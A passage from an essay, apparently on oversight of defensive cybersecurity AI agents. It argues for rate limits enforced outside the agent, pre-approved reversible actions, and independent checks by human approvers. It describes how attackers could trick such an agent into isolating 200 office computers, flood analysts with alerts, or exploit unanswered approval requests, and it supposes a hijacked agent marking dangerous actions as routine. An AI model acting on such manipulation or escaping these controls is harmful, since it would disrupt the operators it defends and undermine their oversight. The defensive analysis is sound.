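A defensive agent should have a limit on how much it can isolate in an hour, and a separate program should enforce that limit. Otherwise, an attacker can exploit a series of actions that are each harmless on their own. Someone who learned what triggers a ten-minute block could trigger it every ten minutes and keep a legitimate supplier out all day. If they could make 200 office computers look infected, the agent would isolate them all and shut down the office.

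Approving an agent's actions in advance also lets people decide calmly. CISA already recommends that response plans specify when staff should disconnect a system and who has the authority to do it. Operators could work through the same questions for an agent with their engineers. They can't anticipate everything, but they will make better decisions than they would during an attack.

This compromise does little for a vehicle in combat, where the useful response may be to delete software that the crew can't restore. It also doesn't cover ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's proposed offensive agent, because there is no guarantee that an agent can reverse damage to a computer its owner doesn't control.

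### What human approval is worth

Every side in this dispute would keep a person in charge of the most serious decisions. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* lists overreliance on AI and "oversight fatigue" among the risks, and advises buyers to ask how a product prevents analysts from trusting it too much. These problems get worse under time pressure. An analyst who receives 60 requests an hour has an average of one minute for each, and some requests require a phone call to the plant.

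An analyst who rejects too many requests slows the defence and draws complaints from colleagues, while approving everything causes no harm on most days. An attacker can exploit this by triggering many genuine but trivial alerts to hide the important one. ASD's ACSC recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. This prevents a hijacked agent from classifying a dangerous action as routine, and lets designers keep the number of requests low enough for people to read them.

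More time doesn't help if the person has no independent evidence. In the tank example, the operator's screen shows 4.05 metres because the false sensor feeds it too. They could study the request for an hour and still approve it. An operator who looks inside the tank adds more protection than three managers who approve the request based on the same screen. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

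The system also needs a rule for when nobody answers a request for approval. If silence counts as consent, an attacker can get an action approved by striking at night or blocking the request, and if it counts as refusal, the attacker can stop the defence the same way. Operators can avoid both outcomes by approving a small, reversible action in advance, such as a ten-minute block that the agent may renew a fixed number of times while the system tries to reach someone.
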